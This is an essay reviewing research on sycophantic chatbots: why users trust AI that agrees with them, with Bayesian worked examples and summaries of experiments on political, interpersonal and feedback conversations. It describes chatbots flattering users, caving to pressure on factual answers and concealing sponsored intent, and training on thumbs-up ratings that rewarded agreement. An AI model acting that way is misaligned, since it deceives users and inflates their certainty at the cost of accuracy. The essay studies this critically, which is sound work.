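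Perceived political allegiance can also make a chatbot less persuasive. In *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities*, participants saw short messages implying that ChatGPT was biased towards the party they opposed. The stronger version of the message reduced ChatGPT's persuasive effect by 28%, so most of the effect remained.

Commercial stakes mattered less. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (2026), 61.2% of shoppers chose a sponsored product when a chatbot promoted it. The share was 55.5% when the researchers labelled these products as sponsored and told participants in advance that the chatbot would promote some of them. In a separate condition, where the researchers instructed the chatbot to hide its intent, it was 40.7%. Hiding its intent may have required the chatbot to use a softer pitch. If so, what it said about the products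 mattered more than whether shoppers knew of its stake.

*Understanding the success and failure of online political debate* comes closest to varying allegiance alone. Its 3,231 British and American participants saw counterarguments from a supporter of their own party or of a rival one. The speaker's party had no significant effect on participants' openness to other views, while evidence and a respectful tone increased it. The study measured openness rather than confidence, but its result is a reason not to assume that allegiance always matters.

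In the political experiments, the chatbot was biased against participants' opinions or tried to change them. Hearing that a chatbot favours the rival party gives people a convenient reason to ignore it. They may be much slower to discount an affirming chatbot's bias towards them, because they would have to stop taking its agreement as a compliment.

### Agreement with and without flattery

Many real chatbots praise the user, which can look like an attempt to please. Sun and Wang tested whether praise changes how people take a chatbot's agreement. They had 224 American adults discuss self-driving cars with a chatbot based on GPT-4o, for about six minutes on average. They chose this topic because opinion was fairly evenly divided in a pretest, with 45% in favour and 40% against.

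Every chatbot began with a balanced overview and asked for the participant's opinion. Some then shifted towards that opinion, giving supporters only the benefits and sceptics only the risks. Others kept presenting both sides. The researchers also instructed half the chatbots to be warm and full of praise and the other half to be neutral and professional, which made four versions.

The main result concerns perceived authenticity. Participants rated how artificial or insincere the replies seemed, and whether the chatbot was "pretending something just to please its users". A high authenticity score means they suspected little of this.

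| Chatbot | Perceived authenticity (1 to 7) | Kept or strengthened their initial view |
|---|---|---|
| Shifts towards the user, neutral tone | 4.09 | 72.9% |
| Shifts towards the user, with praise | 3.55 | 67.9% |
| Gives both sides, neutral tone | 3.71 | 57.1% |
| Gives both sides, with praise | 4.03 | 60.4% |

Participants found agreement less authentic than balance when the chatbot praised them, but more authentic when its tone was neutral. The discounting principle would predict this if praise suggests a second reason for the agreement. One participant who had talked to the version that both praised and agreed compared it to a "yes man". A 26-year-old man who had talked to the neutral version that shifted toward agreement wrote, "I don't think it was doing so because it is programmed to do so." He thought he had been making good points, but the researchers had in fact instructed the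 chatbot to agree with him.

Sun and Wang's study supports both parts of the claim that agreement without flattery raises trust but hardly moves attitudes only with qualifications. Their analysis of the combined effect on trust is indirect. The two features together changed how authentic the chatbot seemed, and people who saw it as more authentic also trusted it more. Participants gave both ratings after the same conversation, so trust could have shaped their impression of authenticity instead. Praise made the chatbot feel more like a social presence (4.10 against 3.56), which was also associated with higher trust.

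The evidence for the authenticity result is fairly weak as well. The combined effect was statistically significant (p = 0.033), but judging by the published standard errors, neither gap between agreement and balance would be reliable by itself. Participants also barely noticed the difference in tone, rating the praising chatbots 4.97 for being complimentary and the neutral ones 4.81.

Sun and Wang found no significant overall change in attitudes. That test averages everyone together, so it would miss a change in which supporters became keener on driverless cars and sceptics became more hostile. In a second analysis, the share of people who kept or strengthened their initial view was highest with the neutral chatbot that shifted towards them. But this analysis counted people who didn't move at all as reinforced, the groups had only about 56 people each, and the average change listed beside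 the rates was slightly larger for the balanced chatbots. Most participants moved by a point or less in any direction. The study therefore gives some evidence that neutral agreement arouses less suspicion, but little evidence that it makes people much surer of their views.

### Why tone is a poor test of allegiance

In Cheng and colleagues' vignette experiment, tone made no significant difference to how right people felt. If readers had taken friendliness as a sign that the chatbot was on their side, they should have discounted its warm affirmation. The lack of a difference is the best evidence against the idea that an even tone gives agreement extra weight.

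Tone did affect one measure in that experiment, participants' trust in the AI's integrity. Affirmation raised this trust by 0.57 points less when the reply was warm. If the analysis used the neutral style as its baseline, as the published figures suggest, affirmation raised trust by about 0.6 points in the neutral style and hardly at all in the warm one. Sun and Wang found much the same pattern in perceived authenticity. People may therefore be a little suspicious of friendly agreement and still accept the AI's verdict.

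However, a chatbot can sound friendly without being on the user's side. A shop assistant can be warm to every customer, and nobody concludes that the assistant would lie for them. Both versions in Cheng and colleagues' experiment came from an AI with no tie to the participant. In their other vignette experiment, the supposed human author was "another person" with no stated connection to the user. None of the groups read agreement from someone they knew to be on their side, so the null results can't show what effect such knowledge would have. The researchers measured how close participants thought the responder was to the user, but the article's main text gives no result for this measure.

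A direct test would keep the reply's wording fixed and randomly vary what participants know about its source. One group could learn that the adviser supports whoever writes to it, another that it judges disputes without knowing which party is asking, and a third that the other party to the quarrel chose it. Each group would need both affirming and critical replies, and some participants should receive no reply. Researchers would also need to measure perceived expertise separately, since an adviser that seems partial may also seem less competent. Before and after reading the reply, participants would rate how much they were in the right and how confident they were about the disputed facts.

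If discounting works as Kelley described, affirmation from the adviser that supports everyone should raise people's ratings less than the same words from the blind judge. Its criticism should count at least as much as the judge's. Affirmation from the other party's adviser should have the largest effect. Testing these predictions would require a large experiment. Judging by its margins of error, Cheng and colleagues' second vignette study, with 801 participants in four groups, could reliably detect a change in the effect of affirmation only if it was about 0.7 points or more. If knowing about an allegiance weakened affirmation by 28%, as the stronger political warning weakened ChatGPT's arguments, the change would be about 0.4 points, and even a simple comparison of two advisers would need around 2,000 people.

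## Why agreement makes the chatbot look more reliable

An adviser's agreement can carry more weight when the adviser seems neutral, but people also judge whether an adviser is neutral by whether it agrees with them. A man who is already sure that his flatmate treated him unfairly may conclude that a chatbot has good judgement because it agrees with him. If he then believes its verdict because he thinks it has good judgement, he is partly using his own opinion as evidence for itself.

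### Why dissent looks like bias

In the 1990s the psychologists Lee Ross and Andrew Ward described naive realism, people's conviction that they see the world as it really is. Someone who is convinced that their flatmate is being unfair will therefore expect any reasonable person who hears the facts to agree. They will assume that a listener who disagrees has misunderstood, is reasoning badly or has a motive for taking the flatmate's side, whereas agreement gives them no reason to look for such an explanation.

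Kathleen Kennedy and Emily Pronin showed in 2008 that people see bias in those who disagree with them, and that this perception made conflicts worse. Participants led to think an opponent was biased responded more combatively, which made them look biased in turn. Kennedy and Pronin studied disagreements between people, but the same reasoning could apply when a chatbot agrees with one side of a dispute. A user who takes its agreement as a neutral verdict might also become quicker to attribute the other person's objections to bias.

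Naive realism could explain why people want honesty from a chatbot and still prefer one that agrees with them, because a chatbot that agrees seems truthful to someone who is sure of being right. Naveed and Fain (2026), in *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, cite an international survey by Coelho and Hale in which people asked for truthfulness in AI more often than any other value.

### When agreement is a fair test of a source

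Judging a source by whether it agrees with you can be rational. The economists Matthew Gentzkow and Jesse Shapiro showed in 2006 that anyone who follows Bayes' rule and is unsure of a source's quality will rate it more highly when its reports match what they already believe. If a newspaper reports that scientists have achieved cold fusion, a reader who thinks this very unlikely should suspect that the newspaper is careless.

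Suppose the man is 90% sure that he was in the right. He asks a source that is equally likely to be one of two kinds. It may be accurate, meaning that it gives the correct answer 90% of the time, or it may answer at random. An accurate source agrees with him if both of them are right (0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81) or if both are wrong (0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01), which makes 82% in total. A random one agrees half the time. After it agrees, the chance that it is accurate is therefore:

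*0.82 / (0.82 + 0.50) = 62%*

If it disagrees, the chance falls to 0.18 / (0.18 + 0.50), or 26%. Disagreement therefore lowers the source's credibility by 24 points, while agreement raises it by only 12. The size of both changes depends on how sure he was before he asked.

| How sure he was of being in the right | Chance the source is accurate, if it agrees | Chance the source is accurate, if it disagrees |
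|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 70% | 57% | 40% |
| 90% | 62% | 26% |
| 99% | 64% | 18% |

The more certain people are of their view, the more they learn, or think they learn, about a source's reliability from whether it agrees with them. People with no opinion learn nothing about the source this way. Because the calculation is based on people's certainty, whether or not it is justified, an honest critic loses the most credibility with those who are most certain, including those who are wrong.

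The example applies better to a verdict than to an account, because a chatbot that has heard only the man's side can't be 90% accurate about what the flatmate said.

### The possibility people leave out

Batista and Griffiths begin their paper with a user who asks Gemini 3 Pro about their idea of writing about sycophantic AI. Gemini calls it "a strong, timely, and high-impact research topic". A researcher who already liked the idea could take this as a sign that Gemini recognises good research, even though a chatbot that praises every proposal would have given the same answer.

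The man with the flatmate has also left out a possibility. He considered a source that is usually right and one that answers at random, but not one that agrees with everybody. Suppose he adds this yes-man and thinks all three equally likely. The last column of the table covers the case where he asks about five unrelated matters, is 90% sure of his view on each, and hears agreement every time.

| Kind of source | Before asking | After one agreement | After one disagreement | After five agreements |
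|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate | 33% | 35% | 26% | 26% |
| Answers at random | 33% | 22% | 74% | 2% |
| Always agrees | 33% | 43% | 0% | 71% |

Agreement now raises the probability that the source is accurate only from 33% to 35%, and makes a yes-man the most likely of the three possibilities. After five agreements, he should be fairly confident that he is talking to a yes-man. If he had considered only the original two possibilities, he would have applied Bayes' rule just as correctly to the same five replies and become 92% sure that the source was accurate.

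The omission has less effect on his belief about the quarrel itself. One agreement should raise that belief from 90% to 95% if he has ruled out the possibility that the chatbot is a yes-man, and to 93% if he hasn't. Counting the reply twice, first as a reason to trust the chatbot more and then as agreement from a more trusted source, would raise it only to about 96%. The greater danger is that he carries his inflated trust over to the next question, where he may be much less sure of himself and more willing to follow the chatbot.

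Real chatbots don't always side with the user. Naveed and Fain gave GPT-5.4-mini 1,591 pairs of posts, each pair telling the same conflict from opposite sides. With no special instructions, the model cleared both narrators in 25% of the pairs. When they told it to put agreement ahead of accuracy, it cleared both in 63%. Even when instructed to judge claims on their merits, it cleared both in 19%, though some of these verdicts may have been reasonable, since each narrator can give a version in which they behaved well. The default model's verdict therefore depended on who was telling the story in some cases, but by no means all.

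A chatbot's feedback on people's work can shift toward their own opinion of it. Naveed and Fain compared a model's comments on the same poem, argument or piece of mathematics with and without a statement of the user's opinion. Among the comparisons that showed a difference, the default model's comments were more positive in 95% of cases when the user said "I really like" the work, but in only 2% when the user said they disliked it. A user who doesn't know this will find that the chatbot often agrees with them about the quality of a work, and may take it for a good critic.

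Gentzkow and Shapiro used their result to explain slanted news. If readers think a newspaper is better when it confirms their beliefs, it can build a reputation for quality by slanting its reports towards those beliefs. The incentive is weaker when readers later find out what happened. A weather forecaster who predicts sunshine whenever people want it will soon lose their trust, but users can rarely check whether a chatbot judged a quarrel correctly.

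Chatbot training can create a similar incentive. Lee (2026), in *맞장구치는 AI를 고르는 건 사람이다*, a post on a Korean blog that uses AI in its writing, summarises OpenAI's explanation of the flattering GPT-4o update. The company had begun to use people's thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as an additional reward in training, which weakened an existing reward that had been limiting sycophancy. People who press thumbs-up because an answer seems right to them are judging the source by their own opinion, and training on their ratings then carries that judgement into the answers other users get.

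### Political chatbots that agree or argue

The most direct evidence that people see an agreeing chatbot as unbiased comes from three experiments with 3,285 participants, reported in *Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence* (Rathje et al., 2025). Hedrih (2026) describes the experiments' designs in *Sycophantic chatbots inflate people’s perceptions that they are “better than average”*.

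In the first experiment, 1,083 Americans had a short conversation with GPT-4o. Some discussed gun control with a version instructed to validate and affirm their view, some with a version instructed to question their beliefs and open them up to other perspectives, and some with a version given no instructions. A control group talked about owning dogs and cats. Participants rated how much they agreed with gun control, and how certain they were, before and after the conversation.

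The second experiment (1,019 people) used GPT-5 and extended the design to abortion, immigration and universal healthcare. The third (1,183 people) added Claude and Gemini and dropped the version without instructions. It also used two versions of both the agreeing and the disagreeing chatbot, one that supplied facts about the topic and one that only validated or disagreed with the participant.

Conversations with the sycophantic chatbots made people's attitudes more extreme and more certain, while the disagreeable chatbots had the opposite effect. These experiments used a conversation about pets as a neutral comparison, which Cheng and colleagues lacked. But the increase in certainty came from chatbots instructed to affirm. According to Conlon and Schwardmann, the standard models in these experiments didn't shift attitudes.

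Participants viewed the sycophantic chatbots as unbiased and the disagreeable ones as highly biased. They had good reason to call the disagreeable chatbots biased, since the researchers had instructed those chatbots to challenge whatever the participant believed. But they overlooked the same one-sidedness in the sycophantic chatbots, which were instructed to support whatever the participant believed. Naive realism predicts this double standard, and the man who forgets that his source might be a yes-man makes the same mistake. The ratings could also partly reflect enjoyment, because people liked the sycophantic chatbots more and may have rated them generously on every question.

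In the third experiment, one-sided facts drove the changes in how extreme and certain people's views were, while validation drove enjoyment. Telling people that their view makes sense may therefore please them without making them much surer of it, unless the chatbot also gives them reasons.

It is unclear how far this applies to a private quarrel. A chatbot can find plenty of accurate facts for either side on gun control, but it can give the man only general information about people like his flatmate, which might persuade him less. A warm reply with no reasons would probably strengthen his belief less than a cool one with several.

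Rathje and colleagues also found that sycophantic chatbots led people to rate themselves further above average on desirable traits such as intelligence and empathy. Someone who becomes more confident in their own judgement has more reason to trust a source that agrees with them. In the example above, a user who goes from 70% to 90% sure would give an agreeing source a 62% chance of being accurate instead of 57%.

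### The reception of an accuracy-first chatbot

Naveed and Fain tested four versions of GPT-5.4-mini that differed only in their instructions. One had no instructions. The accuracy-first version had to judge claims on their merits and keep its position unless the user offered new evidence or a good reason, while remaining respectful. The mildly sycophantic version had to look for reasons the user might be right and disagree very gently. The strongly sycophantic version had to put agreement first, even when this conflicted with the facts.

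The researchers first ran the four versions through automated tests. In one, a simulated user repeatedly pressed the model to accept a wrong answer to a factual question. The versions were about equally accurate on general knowledge questions when nobody pressed them, so the instructions hardly affected the model's knowledge but changed how readily it accepted wrong answers under pressure.

Then 200 people each discussed three statements with one of the versions, for up to seven turns per statement. The statements were that social media companies should moderate content more strongly, that a four-day week should become standard, and that governments should ban single-use plastics. The last two columns of the table show how much higher people rated each version than the accuracy-first one, on five-point scales.

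| Version | Factual answers still correct after pressure | Cleared both sides of a quarrel | Respect | Satisfaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy-first | 82% | 19% | – | – |
| Default | 60% | 25% | +0.78 | +0.64 |
| Mildly sycophantic | 45% | 41% | +0.71 | +0.47 |
| Strongly sycophantic | 9% | 63% | +0.81 | +0.52 |

People also trusted the accuracy-first version about half a point less than the default (3.73 against 4.26), even though it was more reliable. The participants never saw the factual tests, and they were discussing policies on which reasonable people differ, so they had no correct answer to check the chatbot against. The ratings suggest that a chatbot gains little trust from accuracy that users can't see, and may lose trust because of the disagreement that comes with it. Naveed and Fain acknowledge that the ratings don't show that people knowingly prefer wrong answers.

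People rated neither sycophantic version reliably higher than the default on respect, satisfaction or trust. The default may already have been agreeable enough, since it matched the user's stated opinion in 72% to 80% of answers on three sets of test questions where an even-handed model would score about 50%. Its ratings were also already high (4.41 out of 5 for satisfaction), which left little room for improvement. But with only about 50 people per version, the experiment could easily have missed a difference of a quarter of a point.

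Naveed and Fain didn't vary agreement and manner separately, so the accuracy-first version's manner may have put people off. The automated tests make this plausible. The default version was only slightly more likely to tell both sides of a quarrel that they weren't at fault, but it was much more likely to validate the user (78% of replies versus 50%) and to avoid direct disagreement (81% versus 54%). It was also much more likely to accept the user's assumptions (50% versus 20%), which is closer to agreement than to politeness. An accuracy-first chatbot with a gentler manner might lose less trust.

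Although approval differed between versions, participants changed their opinion ratings at similar rates, in 36% to 39% of discussions with each version. Their confidence rose by an average of 0.38 points on a five-point scale, with no reliable difference between versions. The study had no comparison group that didn't use a chatbot, so some of this rise could have come simply from thinking about the topic. Confidence fell in 14% of discussions with the accuracy-first version and 4% of those with the default, but the overall test of this outcome narrowly missed statistical significance after correction for multiple tests.

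In a separate study, 198 people wrote complaint emails and revised them after feedback from one of the four versions. Those with the accuracy-first version added about 15 words to each email, compared with nine for the default. According to an automated grader, their finished emails were not measurably better, perhaps because frank feedback can add little to a short email.

### When people tell liking from learning

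A rational person who hears disagreement should lower their opinion of the source and also become less sure of themselves. In the example of the man with the flatmate, one dissenting reply should reduce his confidence that he was in the right from 90% to 79%. People may instead lower their opinion of the source without becoming less sure of themselves.

Gadget's *What happens when AI disagrees with you?* describes a University of Michigan experiment by Atakan Atamer, Olivia Pinto and colleagues. They gave each of 482 American adults one of three imagined dilemmas, such as whether to forgive a partner who had cheated. Participants made a choice, rated how strongly they believed in it, and received an AI reply that supported or challenged their reasoning. Support made them more confident. A challenge did not significantly reduce their confidence, but it made them see the AI as more "machine-like"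 and less able to understand emotions, and left them less interested in using AI for similar conversations.

This seems too one-sided to fit the Bayesian example. But the dilemmas had no right answer, and someone who decides to forgive a partner may reasonably feel that a chatbot's different values are no reason to reconsider. Rathje and colleagues' disagreeable chatbots did reduce certainty, possibly because people discussed a public issue with them and the chatbots could offer facts about it.

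"Machine-like" was a criticism here, although people who rely on the machine heuristic take being a machine as a sign of impartiality. A user could therefore see a chatbot as neutral because it is a machine when it agrees with them, but criticize it as cold and machine-like when it doesn't.

In *Understanding and Supporting Online Discussion with Opinionated Chatbots*, Song, Yang and colleagues (2026) had 83 participants prepare for an online discussion of a social issue by talking to a chatbot that opposed them, supported them or stayed balanced. Participants trusted the opposing chatbot less but changed their opinions more after talking to it. Those who talked to the supportive chatbot used more agreeable language in the discussion that followed. These results are tentative because each group had fewer than 30 people. The participants also had no existing quarrel with their discussion partners.

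Braden Hall and William Hart's experiment is closer to how people usually use chatbots for personal matters. According to Lee, they asked 438 people to choose a romantic or relationship problem that mattered to them and discuss it with one of three chatbots. One validated their thinking, another challenged it, and the third was a popular model with its ordinary settings. The journal *Computers in Human Behavior* published the results online in October 2026.

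People who talked to the validating chatbot liked it more, enjoyed the conversation more and were more eager to use it again. But people who talked to the challenging one felt they had learned more. They also wrote longer messages and explained their thinking in more depth, which Hall and Hart took as a sign of greater mental effort. The ordinary chatbot affected liking, enjoyment and effort much as the validating one did.

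So these participants did not rate an agreeable chatbot higher on everything. Their answers fit the earlier example, where agreement should raise the man's belief by at most five points and disagreement should lower it by eleven. He can learn more from a dissenting reply even though it lowers his opinion of its source. However, Hall and Hart measured how much people felt they had learned, not whether they understood their relationship better or made a wiser decision. Also, someone who writes a long reply to a critic may be defending their position.

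Recognising the difference may not change which chatbot people choose. The participants who felt they had learned more were less inclined to return to the chatbot that had challenged them.

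## Why agreement feels like being understood, and whether use strengthens the link

People may go back to a chatbot that agrees with them partly because it seems to understand them. Feeling understood could also lead them to give its judgment more weight, since someone who understands a situation is usually better able to judge it. But a listener can fully understand a person and still think they behaved badly, and a chatbot can agree with a user without knowing what they left out.

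### Understanding, validation and agreement

In *Steps toward the ripening of relationship science*, the psychologist Harry Reis (2007) describes a model of intimacy that he and Phil Shaver published in 1988. Reis and Shaver argued that intimacy depends on the listener's response as well as on the speaker sharing private things. Other models at the time equated intimacy with the sharing alone. In their model, a good response makes the speaker feel understood (the listener knows what they are really like), validated (the listener sees value in their qualities and aspirations) and cared for. Reis calls this combination perceived partner responsiveness. His questionnaire for it includes the statements "My partner is aware of what I am thinking and feeling" and "My partner values my abilities and opinions".

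None of these feelings requires the listener to take the speaker's side in a dispute. A wife can know why her husband resents his father, respect his judgement in general, and still think he was unfair to his father at Easter. In practice, these feelings are harder to separate from agreement, because it is easier to believe that somebody values your opinions if they share them. *Responsiveness in romantic partners' interactions* (2023) defines responsiveness partly as a sense that the listener has validated the speaker's "position", which many people would take to include agreeing with it.

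Therapists distinguish understanding from agreement more firmly. Marsha Linehan, the psychologist who developed dialectical behaviour therapy, made validation one of its main techniques. The therapist tells clients that their reactions make sense given their history and circumstances, without approving of everything they did. *Communication in youth mental health clinical encounters* defines validation as understanding and accepting another person's inner experience, "distinct from agreement or approval". It recommends accepting a young person's experience at face value without immediately challenging it. This advice concerns feelings, but the young person could easily conclude that the clinician also believes their version of events.

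The table shows how the three differ in replies to a woman who tells a chatbot that her brother sold their late father's car without asking her and that she has stopped speaking to him.

| What the reply expresses | Example | What follows about the dispute |
|---|---|---|
| Understanding | You expected him to ask you, and you heard about the sale from a neighbour. | Nothing about who was right |
| Validation | It makes sense that you feel hurt. | Her feelings fit what she believes happened |
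| Agreement | You were right to stop speaking to him. | Her conduct was justified, if her account is accurate |

Feeling understood is only modestly related to being understood, according to Reis, Lemay and Finkenauer (2017) in *Toward understanding understanding*. Reis describes a similar result in research on social support, where people's belief that support is available predicts their well-being better than objective records of the support they receive. In his own research on married couples, one spouse's high regard made the other happier only to the extent that the other noticed it. Feeling understood can therefore matter a great deal to someone and still be a poor guide to how much the listener has understood.

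### Why disagreement looks like bad listening

Ren and Schaumberg (2024), in *Disagreement Gets Mistaken for Bad Listening*, ran 11 experiments with 3,396 adults to test whether people judge a listener differently when the listener agrees with them. Participants learned the listener's opinion only after the conversation, so it couldn't have affected how the listener behaved towards them.

In the first experiment in *Disagreement is often mistaken for bad listening* (Young, 2024), students gave their views on a campus issue in a video call. The listener was an actor trained to make eye contact, nod now and then, and say things like "makes sense". Afterwards, each student saw a short form supposedly filled in by the listener. On every form, the listener reported having understood the student and found them thoughtful, but in one version the listener strongly agreed with the student's views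 and in the other strongly disagreed. The students generally thought the listeners had been attentive, but they rated the ones who agreed as more attentive.

That experiment had 116 participants, according to Such Science's *When “You’re Not Listening!” Really Means “You Don’t Agree with Me!”* In another, 388 participants discussed which of two job candidates to hire. When their partner agreed with their choice, they thought the partner had listened better, understood them better and been more engaged. Some participants in the research learned nothing about the listener's opinion. Schaumberg explains in Knowledge at Wharton's *What Makes a Good or Bad Listener* that their ratings fell in between, so the difference didn't come only from people marking down a listener who disagreed.

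The researchers then tried to make the effect disappear by giving people much clearer signs of good or bad listening. Some listeners looked at their phones and showed no sign of having followed the speaker. Others listened intently and could repeat back everything the speaker said. Schaumberg says speakers still rated a distracted listener who agreed above an excellent listener who disagreed.

Ren and Schaumberg attribute this to naive realism, which leads speakers to mistake an unconvinced listener for an inattentive one. The effect remained when they controlled for how much speakers liked the listener, so thinking well of people who agree doesn't fully explain it.

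Inferring understanding from agreement is reasonable up to a point. Suppose a listener who has followed an argument agrees with it 80% of the time, and one who hasn't followed it agrees half the time. If the speaker initially thinks both are equally likely, agreement should raise the chance that the listener followed from 50% to 62%, and disagreement should lower it to 29%. A sycophantic chatbot's agreement is much weaker evidence, because it would often agree anyway. The participants who preferred the distracted listener also gave agreement too much weight, because repeating someone's points accurately is much better evidence of having followed them than agreeing is.

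Respectful listening helped somewhat. When listeners expressed interest in the speaker's view and explained why they disagreed, speakers thought the listeners had listened well but underestimated how much they disagreed. Ren and Schaumberg conclude that showing disagreement and attention at once may be "prohibitively difficult". However, Saluk, Itzchakov and colleagues (2026) found in *Listening across the divide* that good listening improves speakers' well-being even during disagreements.

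These listeners were all people. The Mack Institute at the Wharton School lists a proposal to test whether users are more satisfied with chatbots that signal agreement. A chatbot can restate a long message accurately within seconds, which might reassure users that it has taken in what they wrote even when it disagrees. But listeners who could repeat everything were still rated lower than distracted ones who agreed.

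### How a shared view comes to feel like fact

Shared reality theory, which Curtis Hardin and Tory Higgins set out in 1996, makes the stronger claim that agreement affects how a person sees the thing under discussion as well as how they see the listener. As Higgins, Rossignac-Milon and Echterhoff (2021) restate it, a feeling or belief that someone shares with another person stops feeling subjective and begins to feel like the truth about the world. People seek this experience because they want to understand things and to connect with others. Agreement satisfies both wishes, so a woman who feels relieved when a friend shares her view of her brother may not know whether she has learned something about him or just feels less alone.

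The idea goes back to Leon Festinger, who argued in 1950, according to Echterhoff, Higgins and Levine (2009), that people experience their opinions as valid when others who are similar enough to them share those opinions. The theory describes how valid a belief feels, but whether that feeling is justified depends on what the other person knows. A cousin who has only heard the woman's description of her brother can, by agreeing with her, make her opinion of him feel more valid without adding any evidence for it.

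*If you agree with me, it must be true* (Masi, Lamers and Echterhoff, 2026) tested how agreement affects people's impressions. In four experiments, 1,342 people chose between pairs of job applicants. The researchers deliberately made the choice hard. In most of the experiments, each applicant had an ambiguous description, which mixed good and bad behaviour, and a photograph of a face that earlier raters had found unremarkable. Participants believed that another person was making the same choices alongside them, but this partner was a computer program. It confirmed the choices of some participants but not of others. Participants then attributed traits to the faces under time pressure.

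People whose partner confirmed their choices felt that they shared a reality with the partner. They were also more consistent than other participants in attributing good traits to the applicants they had chosen and bad traits to those they had rejected. In the third experiment, this greater consistency appeared only for traits relevant to the job. The researchers had also expected confirmed impressions to come to mind faster, but the results on speed were inconsistent.

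So agreement from a stranger can strengthen a poorly supported judgement within a few minutes. Masi and colleagues also cite an earlier study by Rossignac-Milon and colleagues (2024), in which participants trusted a partner more as a source of knowledge when the partner confirmed their hiring choices. Confirmation also increased the sense of shared reality by more than 2.7 standard deviations. The size of that effect is not very surprising, because people who have just seen someone make the same choices as them will naturally report that they see things the same way.

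This task differs in important ways from a conversation with a chatbot about a quarrel. Participants thought their partner had seen the same applicants and judged them separately, which would make the partner's agreement real evidence, but a chatbot hasn't met the brother. Participants also thought the partner was human, whereas a chatbot is hardly a similar other in Festinger's sense, even if it writes as though it shared the user's values. Masi and colleagues also expected a lack of confirmation to make people doubt their choices, so part of the difference between the groups could come from doubt rather than agreement.

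If a chatbot's agreement creates a shared reality, users should feel more understood and become surer of their view. One research team has measured both.

### An affirming chatbot against a neutral one

*Sycophantic AI Makes Human Interaction Feel More Effortful and Less Satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026) reports five preregistered studies with 3,075 American adults and 12,766 conversations. The studies ran between January and April 2026, and all used the November 2024 version of GPT-4o.

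They mainly compare an affirming chatbot with a neutral one, which avoids the difficulty with Cheng and colleagues' critical replies. The affirming chatbot had instructions to agree with users and support their reasoning, while the neutral one presented several perspectives without taking a side. Because GPT-4o tends to affirm people even without being told to, the researchers added a second step to remove validating or affirming language from each of the neutral chatbot's draft replies.

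That step made the neutral replies more neutral, but it also means the two chatbots differed in validation as well as agreement. If people feel more understood by the affirming chatbot, it could be because it acknowledges their hurt, not because it tells them they were right. The researchers gave all versions the same instructions on tone, but the studies can't separate the two causes.

In the first study, 228 people described a personal situation and rated how much they would want various kinds of support from someone close to them or from an AI. In the second, 391 people discussed such a situation with one of the two chatbots and rated the support it gave. The table gives the differences in standard deviations.

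| Kind of support | Wanted more from a close person than from an AI | Rated higher from the affirming chatbot than from the neutral one |
|---|---|---|
| Emotional (understanding and care) | 0.77 | 0.54 |
| Esteem (validation and recognition of strengths) | 0.64 | 0.73 |
| Certainty (confidence and clarity on next steps) | 0.29 | 0.39 |
| Informational (advice and new perspectives) | no reliable difference | no reliable difference |

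People want understanding and validation mainly from those close to them, and affirming chatbots provide more of both than neutral ones do. Users didn't find the affirming chatbot more informative, which is some evidence that they don't value its agreement as new information, although they did say it made them more confident about what to do next.

In the third study, 592 participants each named a friend, partner or relative they would normally ask for advice, then talked to one of the chatbots about their situation. Those who talked to the affirming chatbot expected it to take more effort to be understood by this person (0.18 standard deviations, p = 0.03). They also felt more strongly that they had already talked the matter through enough (0.26).

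Both effects are small. With a difference of 0.18, a random person from the affirmed group would expect more effort than a random person from the other group about 55% of the time, compared with 50% if the chatbots had no effect. The researchers measured expectations and didn't follow the conversations, which may have gone well. But the second effect matters for corroboration, because someone who feels that they have talked enough may never ask a sister who was at the party and knows things that the chatbot has no access to.

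### No added blame after one conversation

In an additional preregistered study, Ibrahim and colleagues had 1,099 people who weren't among the 3,075 discuss conflicts. They tested whether an affirming chatbot would worsen people's opinion of the other person in a quarrel. A single conversation with it didn't make people blame the other person more, or consider that person's perspective less, than a conversation with the neutral chatbot did.

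The experiment was large enough that, if the researchers divided the participants evenly between the two chatbots, they had a good chance of detecting a difference of about 0.17 standard deviations. The result makes it more likely that criticism accounted for much of the gap between Cheng and colleagues' affirmed and criticised participants.

However, the two studies measured different things. A man can become more certain that he was right to leave a dinner early without blaming his host any more than before. Users may also have taken the neutral chatbot's failure to object as mild approval. The study did not include repeated conversations about the same quarrel.

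### Three weeks of conversations

In the fourth and longest study, the researchers recruited 1,400 people to match the American population in age, gender and ethnicity, and analysed data from 1,364. They randomly assigned participants to the affirming chatbot, the neutral one, a challenging one that questioned their views and offered counterarguments, or no chatbot. Participants with a chatbot had 12 conversations over three weeks, each 7 to 20 turns long. They chose from 16 topics, all about something they had done or were considering that might be unwise, such as ending a friendship, refusing to help someone or neglecting sleep. The chatbots kept no memory of earlier conversations.

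People generally prefer to ask friends and family for advice. This preference was 0.37 points weaker on a seven-point scale (0.19 standard deviations) in the affirming group than in the neutral group. The difference appeared early and lasted all three weeks.

Ibrahim and colleagues then used mediation analysis, which estimates how much of an effect passes through another measured variable. Feeling understood by the chatbot accounted for 59% of the shift towards AI advice, the perceived helpfulness of the conversations for 48%, and better mood for 34%. The percentages add up to more than 100 because the measures overlap. Increased certainty didn't explain the shift. These estimates are less reliable than the estimate of the shift itself, because the researchers could randomly assign people to chatbots but not to feeling understood. Someone who liked the chatbot may have rated it highly on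 everything.

Compared with both other chatbot groups, participants with the affirming chatbot also found their conversations more helpful, felt better after them, and were more inclined to act on the advice. They were more certain of their views than participants with the challenging chatbot, but not reliably more certain than those with the neutral one. As in the conflict study, affirmation seems to clearly affect people's views only when compared with opposition.

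In close relationships, feeling understood can make people more open-minded. The title of a 2018 paper by Reis and colleagues says that perceived responsiveness "promotes intellectual humility". Feeling understood by the affirming chatbot had no such benefit, as the affirming and neutral groups hardly differed in humility (0.01 standard deviations). They also hardly differed in how understood people felt by other humans. There was no reliable sign that affirmation made people think themselves better than average, which differs from what Rathje and colleagues found after single conversations about politics.

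Participants in the affirming group were slightly less satisfied with their real-life social interactions than those in the neutral group (5.51 against 5.70 out of 7), although they spent about as much time with others. The researchers link the lower satisfaction to how understood participants felt by the chatbot compared with other people. Both groups felt more understood by people, but the gap was 0.56 points in the neutral group and only 0.13 in the affirming group. The narrower gap accounted for 41% of the difference in satisfaction.

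The satisfaction figures compare two groups of chatbot users, so they don't establish that the affirming chatbot made anyone less satisfied with their social life than before. The neutral chatbot might have made its users slightly more satisfied. The group without a chatbot can't provide a week-by-week baseline because its members completed only the first and last surveys.

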